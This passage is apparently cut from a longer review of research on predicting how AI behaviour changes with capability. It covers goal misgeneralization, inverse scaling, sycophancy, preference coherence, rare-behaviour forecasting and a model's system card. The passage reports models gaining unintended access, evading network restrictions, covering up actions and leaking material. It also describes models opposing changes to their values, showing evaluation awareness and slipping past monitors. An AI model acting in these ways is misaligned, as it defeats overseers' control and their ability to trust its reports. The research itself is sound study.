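The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, one small model went from choosing A 27% of the time to 77%. When the same model had to choose between honest work and something harmful, it chose the harmful option in 84% of attempts if that option was A, but never if it was B. An observer who saw only the version with the harmful option as A could have concluded that the model had learned to prefer harmful options. Further training with shuffled options removed the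 habit in some models, but in two of this model's three training runs, it still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a generalization failure. They trained a model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. At first the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Accuracy on the B questions fell because training had selected Alice, who refuses them, not because the model had lost the ability to answer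 them.

In a version with dates, training on tasks labelled 2025 improved the model on those tasks but not on tasks labelled 2026 or 2027, and further training on the 2026 tasks didn't improve it on the 2027 ones. A developer who kept retraining such a model on the latest tasks would see it succeed each time but learn nothing about how it would do on the next year's tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to look much like this. Their experiments show that a model can succeed in training and still fail elsewhere, but they don't show how often this happens.

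### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

The observers in the CoinRun experiment could easily have been wrong about the agent's goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an agent can be unpredictable even to someone who knows its goal, because the same record can fit different beliefs about the world. They make three assumptions:

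1. The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, meaning a set of rules for how each thing depends on others, which it can use to work out what would happen if something changed.
2. The agent is "grounded", so for every action open to it, its model correctly predicts how often each result will follow in the familiar environment.
3. It takes whichever action its model rates highest for a measure of success that the observer can also see, scaled from 0 to 1.

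The observer knows how often each combination of circumstances and results followed each action, but she can't see the agent's causal model. She wants to know whether she can rule out any of the agent's actions when someone fixes one circumstance at a particular value. Bellot and colleagues call the agent "weakly predictable" if at least one action is worse than some alternative according to every causal model that fits her evidence. They call it "strongly predictable" if she can rule out all actions but one.

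Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, a tablet and an injection. Two in every five patients have blood pressure at a certain level, where the injection works for all of them and the tablet for half. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

The observer can't be sure that the AI will choose the injection, though that is the obvious guess. Blood pressure and recovery may share hidden causes, such as fitness, so the three patients whose blood pressure had been different might not respond like the other two. According to one causal model, the injection would now work for 80% of patients and the tablet for 20%, while another model puts these figures at 40% and 80%. Both models reproduce every figure in the hospital's records, so the observer can't tell which one the AI has.

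### The inequality

Call the new condition z, and the two actions a and b. The observer knows how each action performed in past cases where z held. In the worst case for a, it would fail in all the others, and in the best case for b, it would succeed in all the others:

worst case for a = P(z and success | a)

best case for b = P(z and success | b) + 1 − P(z | b)

She can rule out b if the worst case for a is better than the best case for b. When the result is either success or failure, this simplifies to:

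P(z and success | a) + P(z and failure | b) > 1

In words, we add how often the condition held and a succeeded to how often the condition held and b failed. If the total is more than 1, the agent will not choose b while a is available. In the medical example, the total is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for ruling out the tablet and 0.2 for ruling out the injection, so she can't rule out either.

The full theorem also covers an agent that sees some context c before it acts, such as the patient's age. If Y is the measure of success and E is its average, the observer can rule out b when:

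E(Y | a, c, z) × P(c, z | a) ÷ [P(c, z | a) + 1 − P(z | a)] > [E(Y | b, c, z) × P(c, z | b) + 1 − P(z | b)] ÷ [P(c, z | b) + 1 − P(z | b)]

The term 1 − P(z) is the share of past cases in which the condition did not hold. Both sides are calculated as if all of these cases would turn up in context c. The left side also takes a to fail in them, and the right side takes b to succeed.

Suppose the treatments work as well as before at the relevant blood pressure, but that level is more common among past patients:

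| Past patients at that level | Worst case for the injection | Best case for the tablet | Can she rule out the tablet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.80 | No |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | No |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.55 | Yes |

With these success rates, more than two-thirds of past patients must have had the relevant blood pressure. Even if the injection always worked and the tablet never did, more than half of them must have had it, as long as the treatments don't affect blood pressure. If no past patient had it, both terms in the simple inequality are zero, and we can't rule anything out from the record.

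A better analysis of the same record would not help, because whenever the inequality fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two causal models that fit the record but favour different actions. They also show that if the agent learns that blood pressure will change, but not how, no record of any length can rule out any action.

The results are weaker if the agent pursues a proxy for the measure the observer sees. In the medical example, the observer still learns a little if the AI's own idea of health agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of successful cases, but she learns nothing if she has no information about how the two are related. Close agreement in training isn't enough to predict behaviour in new situations. In CoinRun, going right agreed perfectly with getting the coin during training, but no training level had the coin in the middle.

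The theorem concerns what an observer can prove from the record. She might still reasonably bet on the injection because she finds the second causal model far-fetched, but she would be relying on a view about which models AI systems tend to learn. Bellot and colleagues show that extra assumptions of this kind, such as that the records include everything that affects both blood pressure and recovery, can narrow the range of possibilities. With the theorem, an observer can tell how much of a confident prediction comes from such assumptions and how much from the record.

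### What a capability jump changes

The inequality uses facts about how the world responds to each action, so it applies to any agent that has the same goal and actions and is grounded in the same environment. If the record rules out the tablet for today's system, it also does so for a far more capable successor that meets those conditions.

A large capability gain makes it harder to prove from past behaviour how an AI will act in new situations. The new system may be able to take actions that no earlier system could, and there is no record of their consequences. Its goal may differ from its predecessor's, particularly if developers trained it from scratch. It may also base its decisions on things the observer never recorded, such as signs that it is being tested.

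When the record is compatible with several actions, the old system's choices are weak evidence of what the new one will do. Suppose the earlier medical AI had treated some patients on the second drug and had always given them the injection. That would suggest it had a causal model in which the injection works better for them. A successor could be just as accurate about ordinary patients but have the other causal model. A different agent made the earlier choices, so they help predict the successor's only if something about how developers build both systems gives them similar beliefs.

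Greater capability could make an agent's beliefs easier to infer. An agent that predicts correctly in many environments has fewer ways to be wrong about the world, so an observer who knows the true causal relations can work out much of what it believes. This helps less when the agent understands the world better than the observer does, and it doesn't show what the agent wants.

Retraining the same model can also change more than developers intend. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes studies in which training a language model on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, made it misaligned on many others. After retraining a model, a developer therefore can't assume that its past behaviour still predicts what it will do on tasks the retraining didn't cover.

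### Tests that can tell two goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for test levels in which the intended goal and a proxy lead to different behaviour. Behaviour on other levels gives no evidence about which goal an agent has. Success on ten thousand more levels with the coin at the end would have a likelihood ratio of 1, since an agent that wants coins and an agent that goes right would both succeed.

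On the right test, one failure is much stronger evidence than one success. Suppose an agent that wants coins gets 95% of the coins that have been moved, while one that ignores coins still touches 55% of them on its way. If an agent gets a moved coin, the likelihood ratio is 95/55, or about 1.7, in favour of its wanting coins. If it misses one, the ratio is 45/5, or 9, in favour of its ignoring them.

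Training on levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy can also change which goal an agent learns. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level later found them anywhere in the level. The original levels already varied in layout and obstacles, but not in the coin's position. A developer has to suspect a proxy before she can design a test for it, and a language model's goals have many more possible proxies than a coin does.

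Changing the environment deliberately helps for a similar reason. Bellot and colleagues prove that the range of possible choices narrows if the agent is grounded in several environments. Suppose the new hospital will fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 30% of past patients had the relevant combination. From the ordinary record alone, we can't rule out that the AI will choose the tablet. But suppose the AI has also learned from a trial that put everyone on that diet, and 75% of the trial's patients had the relevant blood pressure. If the success rates are the same as before, we can now rule out the tablet. A trial that fixed both blood pressure and diet would allow a direct comparison.

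Economists face a version of this problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) proposes using economists' methods to estimate what an AI acts as if it were trying to maximise. It cautions that the estimate holds only for the contexts and prompts that produced the choices, and that researchers must test whether it applies elsewhere.

### Looking inside the model

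Two models that behave identically on every available test may still work differently inside. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether such differences can predict behaviour on new inputs. They trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every training example was consistent with two rules. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The string ")(" satisfies the first rule but not the second.

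All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings where the rules gave different answers, most followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. A small group classified strings by their first bracket, a shortcut that could not have produced their near-perfect scores on familiar strings. The researchers think this shortcut was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

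Li and colleagues then looked at attention patterns, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of its input. In some models, these patterns tracked whether the brackets were properly nested, even on familiar strings where nesting made no difference to the answer. Those models usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. But when the researchers disabled parts of the models, they found that some of these patterns worked against the rule, so a pattern could help predict a model's behaviour without causing it.

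This is direct evidence that inspection can sometimes distinguish systems with the same record. But the researchers could check the connection because they had hundreds of small models and had measured how those models behaved on new strings. Nobody will have hundreds of examples of the first system built after a large capability gain, and a sign that is reliable in smaller models may mean something else in that system.

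For a single language model, knowing what causes its answers seems to be a safer guide to new situations. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would still answer correctly after details of a question changed, such as its language or currency. A common method of reading the model's internal state scored 0.96 on familiar questions about prices but only 0.63 after the currency symbol changed (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A method that checked whether the model was still carrying out the steps that produce a correct answer fell from 0.91 to 0.86, and it was the best method on eight of ten such changes. However, this method predicts errors rather than goals, and researchers must already know roughly how the model solves the task to use it.

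Two studies compared tools that read a model's internals with questioning the model. In *Pando* (2026), an auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model explained its decisions faithfully, questioning it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the best internal tools improved predictions by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Developers most need an independent check in such cases, because they can't trust what the model says about itself. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that auditors identified hidden behaviours 59% of the time with an add-on that trains a model to describe what it has learned, and 44% of the time with the best tool for reading its internals.

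## Extrapolating behaviour from smaller models to larger ones

Developers often train the same kind of model in several sizes. If a behaviour changes steadily from the smallest to the largest, they can extend the pattern to a model that nobody has built yet. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the behaviour in models of rising size or capability.
2. Fit a curve to the results.
3. Use the curve to predict the behaviour of the next model.
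4. Build that model and check.

Size usually means either the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model, or the amount of computation that went into training. The method works well for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss tends to fall as a power of size:

loss ∝ (number of parameters)^−α

If α is 0.1, for example, a model with ten times as many parameters has about 21% lower loss. But two models with similar loss can respond quite differently to the same request, so a trend in behaviour needs separate evidence.

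In a fair test, the forecaster writes down her prediction before anyone measures the larger model. Suppose a model gives in to pressure from users in 10% of conversations, a model ten times larger does so in 20%, and one a hundred times larger in 40%. For a model a thousand times larger than the first, a straight line predicts about 53%, an S-shaped curve about 61%, and continued doubling 80%. Three points are too few to tell which curve is right. If the new model gives in 60% of the time, a forecaster who chooses afterwards can pick the S-shaped curve and claim success, though she probably wouldn't have picked it beforehand.

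### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they grow. Entrants had to show the trend on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that an entry couldn't win by exploiting quirks of GPT-3. They received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes. They gave no first or second prizes because no entrant showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world.

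People find these tasks easy. One question asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". On questions like this, small models guessed, while many larger ones did worse than guessing, apparently because they overlooked the "not". McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes for such failures:

| Suggested cause | Example task | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instruction | Repeat a sentence exactly, spelling mistake included | Correcting the mistake |
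| The model imitates bad patterns in its training text | Infer from "if P then Q" and "not Q" that P is false | Missing the inference |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Answer a question with "not" in it | Answering as if the "not" weren't there |
| The examples in the prompt mislead | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost | Judging the bet by whether it won |

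The contest's models had at most 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the tests with Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about 4.5 times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As the PaLM models got larger, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. Training computation had varied by a factor of more than 100,000 among the contest's models, so a fairly small extension of the range reversed most of the trends.

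Wei and colleagues speculate that scores can fall and then rise as models grow because medium-sized models often do the easier, distracting task instead of the intended one. In an invented example, a small model can do neither task, so it guesses between two options and scores 50%. A medium-sized model overlooks the "not" in 60% of questions, reads 10% correctly and guesses the rest, so it scores 25%. A large model overlooks the "not" in only 10%, reads 80% correctly and guesses the rest, so it scores 85%. Extending a straight line through the first two scores would have given 0% for the large model. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation.

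The recovery was often incomplete. On several tasks, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest. PaLM was also the only model family that reached such a large size, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of Google's training methods. On a task about repetitive algebra, for example, PaLM improved with size while GPT-3 and the Anthropic models got worse. OpenAI's GPT-4 also recovered on the betting task, scoring 100% after accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5. But it still did badly when asked to complete a famous quotation with an altered ending.

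A good trend can reverse too. One contest task tested whether models would obey an instruction to ignore any later instructions hidden in a text. Performance at first improved with model size, then got worse. For safety, this is the more dangerous kind of reversal, because the smaller models all give reassuring results. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that alignment in general could reverse this way once models can recognise tests. In 2023 they thought models weren't yet good at this, but OpenAI has since found signs of evaluation awareness in its models.

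The direction of a trend also depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added a single solved example, performance no longer fell steadily as models grew on any of the four remaining tasks. When they also asked for step-by-step reasoning, PaLM models of every size got nearly perfect scores on the "if P then Q" task.

McKenzie and colleagues most expect a recovery when the cause is a distracting task or misleading examples, because a capable enough model can work out what the user wants. They find it harder to predict what will happen with the other two causes. Even where they expect a recovery, they don't know how to predict the model size at which it will happen.

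Inverse scaling still occurs in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 standard benchmark problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, including within the Llama family, which ranges from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. These problems made up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. A search of a large benchmark will find some such problems by chance, but similar results in four model families make it less likely that chance explains all of them. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea to reasoning length, with tasks on which models become less accurate the longer they reason.

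### Sycophancy and size

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is one of the unwanted tendencies that seemed to grow with model size. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in 2022 Perez and colleagues automatically generated large sets of test questions and found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer. They also found that training on human ratings made models favour liberal answers to political questions, and that this bias was stronger in larger models.

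*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports a similar pattern in PaLM. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by a further 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. Each step made the model roughly eight times larger, so the growth was slowing. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions raised its sycophancy by 26.0% on average, more than either increase in size did.

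Sycophancy did not clearly keep rising in later models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares models by release date and finds all of them sycophantic. The first few were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the upward trend has been small and statistically insignificant (p = 0.136). Release date is only a rough proxy for size, and developers changed their training methods over the same period. Anyone extending the 2022 trend to future products would have had to predict those changes too.

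*SycoPhantasy* (2026) found the opposite relation. Small models that can process images scored fantasy characters, and the larger of these models were much less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size. However, the reported statistics correspond to only six models, and giving a picture an undeserved score is a different behaviour from agreeing with someone's politics.

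*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, concludes that the effect of size on sycophancy depends on the setting. An apparent effect of size could come from the model family, the test design or the human preference data. The survey cites work by Shapira and Benade showing that training on human preferences can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the bias in the comparisons people make. If so, a developer predicting the next model's sycophancy should probably examine the model's training data before considering its size.

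### Coherence of preferences

Grace considered it an empirical question whether more capable systems come under strong pressure to be consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether more capable language models have more coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They asked most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

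They then assumed that each outcome has an average value to the model, μ, and that this value varies from one occasion to the next with variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)]

Here Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the average values are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose x about 80% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these values to some of a model's choices and checked how well they predicted the rest. A model with no stable ranking would be hard to predict this way.

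More capable models were easier to predict and had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions instead, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked their highest-ranked option a little over 60% of the time.

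More capable models were more averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, while their mildly favourable attitude to other kinds of power didn't change with capability. More capable models were also more opposed to having their own values changed, as Bostrom's argument about goal preservation would suggest. But these findings come from answers to hypothetical questions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the answers do not show that current models actively resist such changes.

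The measure of capability limits how far anyone can extend these trends. Mazeika and colleagues used scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with a ceiling of 100%, so a large gain in capability might barely show on their graphs.

### How the question affects the preferences

Critics of such experiments point out that a model's choice can depend on the form of the question. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labelled A. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a sign of indifference, because the model consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They averaged the answers across both orderings of the options, so that "always A" counted as an even split. This made the models' other choices easier to predict.

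This is a reasonable defence of the averages, but it leaves some doubt about the trend. Larger models are less likely to stick to one letter, so they may appear more coherent partly because they are better at answering this kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, spelling, wording and labels, and found that the rankings stayed much the same. They report these checks for only two models, GPT-4o and its smaller version, which is too few to show how sensitivity to wording changes with size.

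*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the formula above, which treats every inconsistency as random variation around a single ranking. It finds that the inconsistencies have a pattern and remain even when the prompt and the order of the options stay fixed. A model may have several rankings and use different ones for different comparisons. A single ranking could then still predict most of its choices, but the errors would cluster in particular kinds of comparison, and a forecaster wouldn't know which ranking the model would apply to a new kind.

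One result from *Utility Engineering* has nevertheless held up. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices set aside for checking. As its title indicates, though, such preferences can fail to work as incentives. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested the preferences themselves more strictly. The test uses sets of seven statements, ranked from least to most preferable, and compares each statement with the same 30 alternatives. If a model's values are coherent, a better statement should beat a given alternative at least as often as a worse one does.

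### Coherence of errors

A model with a consistent ranking of outcomes might still act erratically on a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They give a model the same task at least 30 times in most of their experiments and divide its error into two parts:

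error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10 and each of three models answers twice:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 and 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
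| 10 and 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The third model has half the error of the first but is more incoherent. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. They got similar results with two other versions.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The clearest pattern was that errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often.

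The effect of size was less consistent. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, and larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors also became more coherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size because bias fell faster than variance, though this trend was noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Increasing the size of these models also reduced bias much faster than variance, as if they learned what the target was sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

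Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One reason for caution is that incoherence is the proportion of error due to variance, so it can rise while bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 20 to 3 and variance from 20 to 7, incoherence rises from 50% to 70%, even though the larger model is much less erratic than the smaller one.

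A more serious problem is that their tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They acknowledge that bias could dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was competent and consistent, and a larger version with the same training might well have run past it more reliably.

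Variable answers don't always mean that a model lacks a goal. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers measured how much the text of the answers varied, without comparing them to a right answer. A model with the consistent goal of avoiding shutdown could score high for variation by describing several ways to do it, much as a chess engine can win by many routes.

The trend may also depend on models having few ways to correct themselves. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 1, averaging four answers cuts variance to 0.25 and incoherence from 50% to 20%. An agent usually can't average irreversible actions, but it could check its plans before acting. Letting models reason longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet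 4, possibly because they caught more of their own mistakes. A system that became much better at correcting itself after a capability jump could depart from the trend.

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measured different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether more capable models are more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to answer short questions with a single letter, while Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence on hard problems and in long chains of reasoning. Both studies found that larger models were more consistent on easy questions. Tasks that are hard for one model may be easy for a much more capable one, so a large capability gain could make a model's behaviour more consistent on today's tasks but leave it erratic on the new tasks that people then give it.

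### Forecasting rare behaviour

A different kind of extrapolation predicts what a model will do across many more requests than its developer has tested. A model may behave well in a thousand tests and still do something dangerous once in a million requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance of such rare behaviour from a small set of tests, even if it never appears in them.

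They begin by measuring, for each test request, the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A request that nearly always gets a safe answer may still get an unsafe one in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. They then convert each probability into a score and use the ten highest scores to fit a straight line:

score = −log(−log p)

log(1/n) = a × score + b

Here n describes how unusual a request is, so n = 1,000 refers to the score that only one request in a thousand reaches. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Since a is negative, the score rises steadily with the logarithm of n, and every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same fraction. If that fraction is 0.75, the forecast might look like this:

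| Riskiest request in | −log p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Someone who noticed only that p had grown tenfold between the first two rows might have predicted 10% for the last.

The total risk can be high even if no single request is very risky. The probability of at least one unwanted response is:

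1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%.

In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the riskiest request in a larger set of 10,000 to 90,000 was to draw out a specific harmful answer about dangerous chemicals or biological agents. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000. Some misses were very large, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a bell curve, had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

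The researchers also tested power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different background instructions, such as acting as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points across all questions, and by 14 points on questions where no instruction in the small test had made the misaligned answer the likelier one. Developers most need forecasts in these latter cases. A model's choice on a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it would do with real tools.

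The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, but real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when one fails. The method also predicts the behaviour of only one fixed model. A more capable successor would have its own probabilities for every request, and the formula doesn't predict how these would differ from the current model's. The method is therefore useful between training a model and releasing it, but not before training.

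### When a trend may hold across a jump

A behavioural trend is most reliable when the larger model is trained the same way as the smaller ones. In PaLM, instruction training changed sycophancy more than an eightfold increase in size did, so a forecast based only on the next model's size would have left out the larger influence. Developers can keep the training method fixed within a family of research models, but they usually change it between products.

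The forecaster also has to measure the same behaviour in the same way across model sizes. Agreeing with a user's politics and giving pictures generous scores are both called sycophancy, but a trend in one is weak evidence about the other. Adding a solved example to the prompt was enough to change the direction of some trends in PaLM.

The hardest condition to meet is that the added ability must not open up new options. Small and large models choose from the same answers to a multiple-choice question, so a trend in how often they agree with a user may continue. But if five successive models are unable to evade a monitor, their evasion rates are all zero, and a curve fitted to those rates will predict zero for the sixth model even if that model can evade it. The first informative result comes from the first model that has the ability, when developers may already have to decide whether to release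 it.

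## What successive AI models have shown

Each new AI model is a rough natural experiment in how behaviour changes with capability. Its developer runs many of the tests used on earlier models, observes how people use the new one, and can compare the results with records of how earlier models behaved. The comparison may show changes in behaviour, but other things usually change along with capability, so the cause can be hard to identify.

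Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, showed an unusually fast rise in abilities. With little human help, it could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, for defending software.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the model as its best-aligned so far by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension the company can measure. Yet Anthropic also thinks the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any it has released.

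### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic explains this with an analogy to mountaineering. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and skilled guides can take them to more dangerous and remote places.

The company describes three ways greater capability adds risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts on a bad motive or misunderstands a request. It often works in ways an average user finds hard to follow. People also give it more autonomy and more powerful tools, and watch it less closely.

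A simple formula shows how a safer model can do more harm:

expected harm = number of actions × failure rate × harm per failure

With invented numbers:

| | Actions | Failure rate | Failures | Harm per failure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Newer model | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

The newer model fails a tenth as often per action but does 20 times as much harm. Its failure rate would have to fall to 1 in 2 million to bring the total back down to 100.

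Harm also depends on oversight, because a harmful action has to get past safeguards. Suppose monitors catch 90% of the older model's failures but only 80% of the newer one's, because its methods are harder to follow. The older model's total becomes 10 and the newer model's 400, so the newer model now does 40 times as much harm.

### Testing the analogy

In the mountaineering example, greater skill leads a guide to take harder routes, where each mistake is more likely to kill someone. The guide is imaginary and the example contains no accident records, so it shows only that greater care and greater danger can occur together.

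Much of this link also holds for AI models. Anthropic reports that its staff came to use Mythos Preview quite broadly as it proved reliable, often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had. In some respects the AI case looks worse. A guide is roped to the clients, and so has a reason for caution that a model may lack. A guide also leads one party at a time, while a model can run in thousands of copies. But developers can limit how a model is used, as Anthropic did when it restricted access.

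Commercial aviation is an equally good competing analogy. Airlines carry many times more passengers than they did in the early 1970s, but fewer people die in crashes in a typical year because accident rates fell faster than traffic grew. The same formula describes both cases, so we need data on AI to choose between them.

Anthropic used the analogy of a skilled guide to explain a judgement it had reached on other grounds, so the analogy should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. It also doesn't help predict the next model's behaviour, because it assumes the guide is careful without explaining where that care came from or whether it would last if the guide became more skilled.

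### Whether Mythos Preview was a jump

Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. It fitted one straight line to the scores of its leading models up to a chosen point and another to the scores of those after it. By the slopes of these lines, the recent rate of progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on which of three points Anthropic chose.

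Mythos Preview appeared above the trend set by earlier models, but the margin of error was large because most benchmarks were too easy to measure it precisely. After interviewing the people involved, its developer attributes the gains it could identify to human research and says AI assistance was not a significant cause.

Claude Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview two months later, was above the old trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. It scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best-scoring version of Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic concludes that progress had returned to its old rate from a higher starting point.

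Two models are too few to confirm this, especially because the intervals around their scores are about seven and eight points wide. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is consistent with either a single jump or a lasting acceleration.

### How often Mythos Preview misbehaved

Anthropic measured unwanted behaviour during training, in internal use and in tests:

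| Behaviour | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Gained more access than intended after meeting an obstacle | About 0.2% | Training episodes |
| Tried to get round network restrictions | About 0.05% | Training episodes |
| Succeeded in getting round them | About 0.01% | Training episodes |
| Tried to get round restrictions to finish a user's task | Under 0.01% | Responses in internal use |
| Behaved in a clearly dishonest way | Under 0.0002% | Responses in internal use |
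| Clearly covered up something it had done | Under 0.0001% | Coding sessions in internal use |
| Took a destructive action when a test tempted it to | 0.3% | Simulated tasks |

These rates have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable. One coding session may contain hundreds of responses, and a test designed to elicit failures should produce more of them than ordinary work does. The rates for internal use also include earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version.

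There were a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In the severe ones, while carrying out a task, the model bypassed access controls, made private technical material public or stopped other people's work. Nearly all the incidents, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model that predated some of Anthropic's most effective training changes. Those versions were already less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model.

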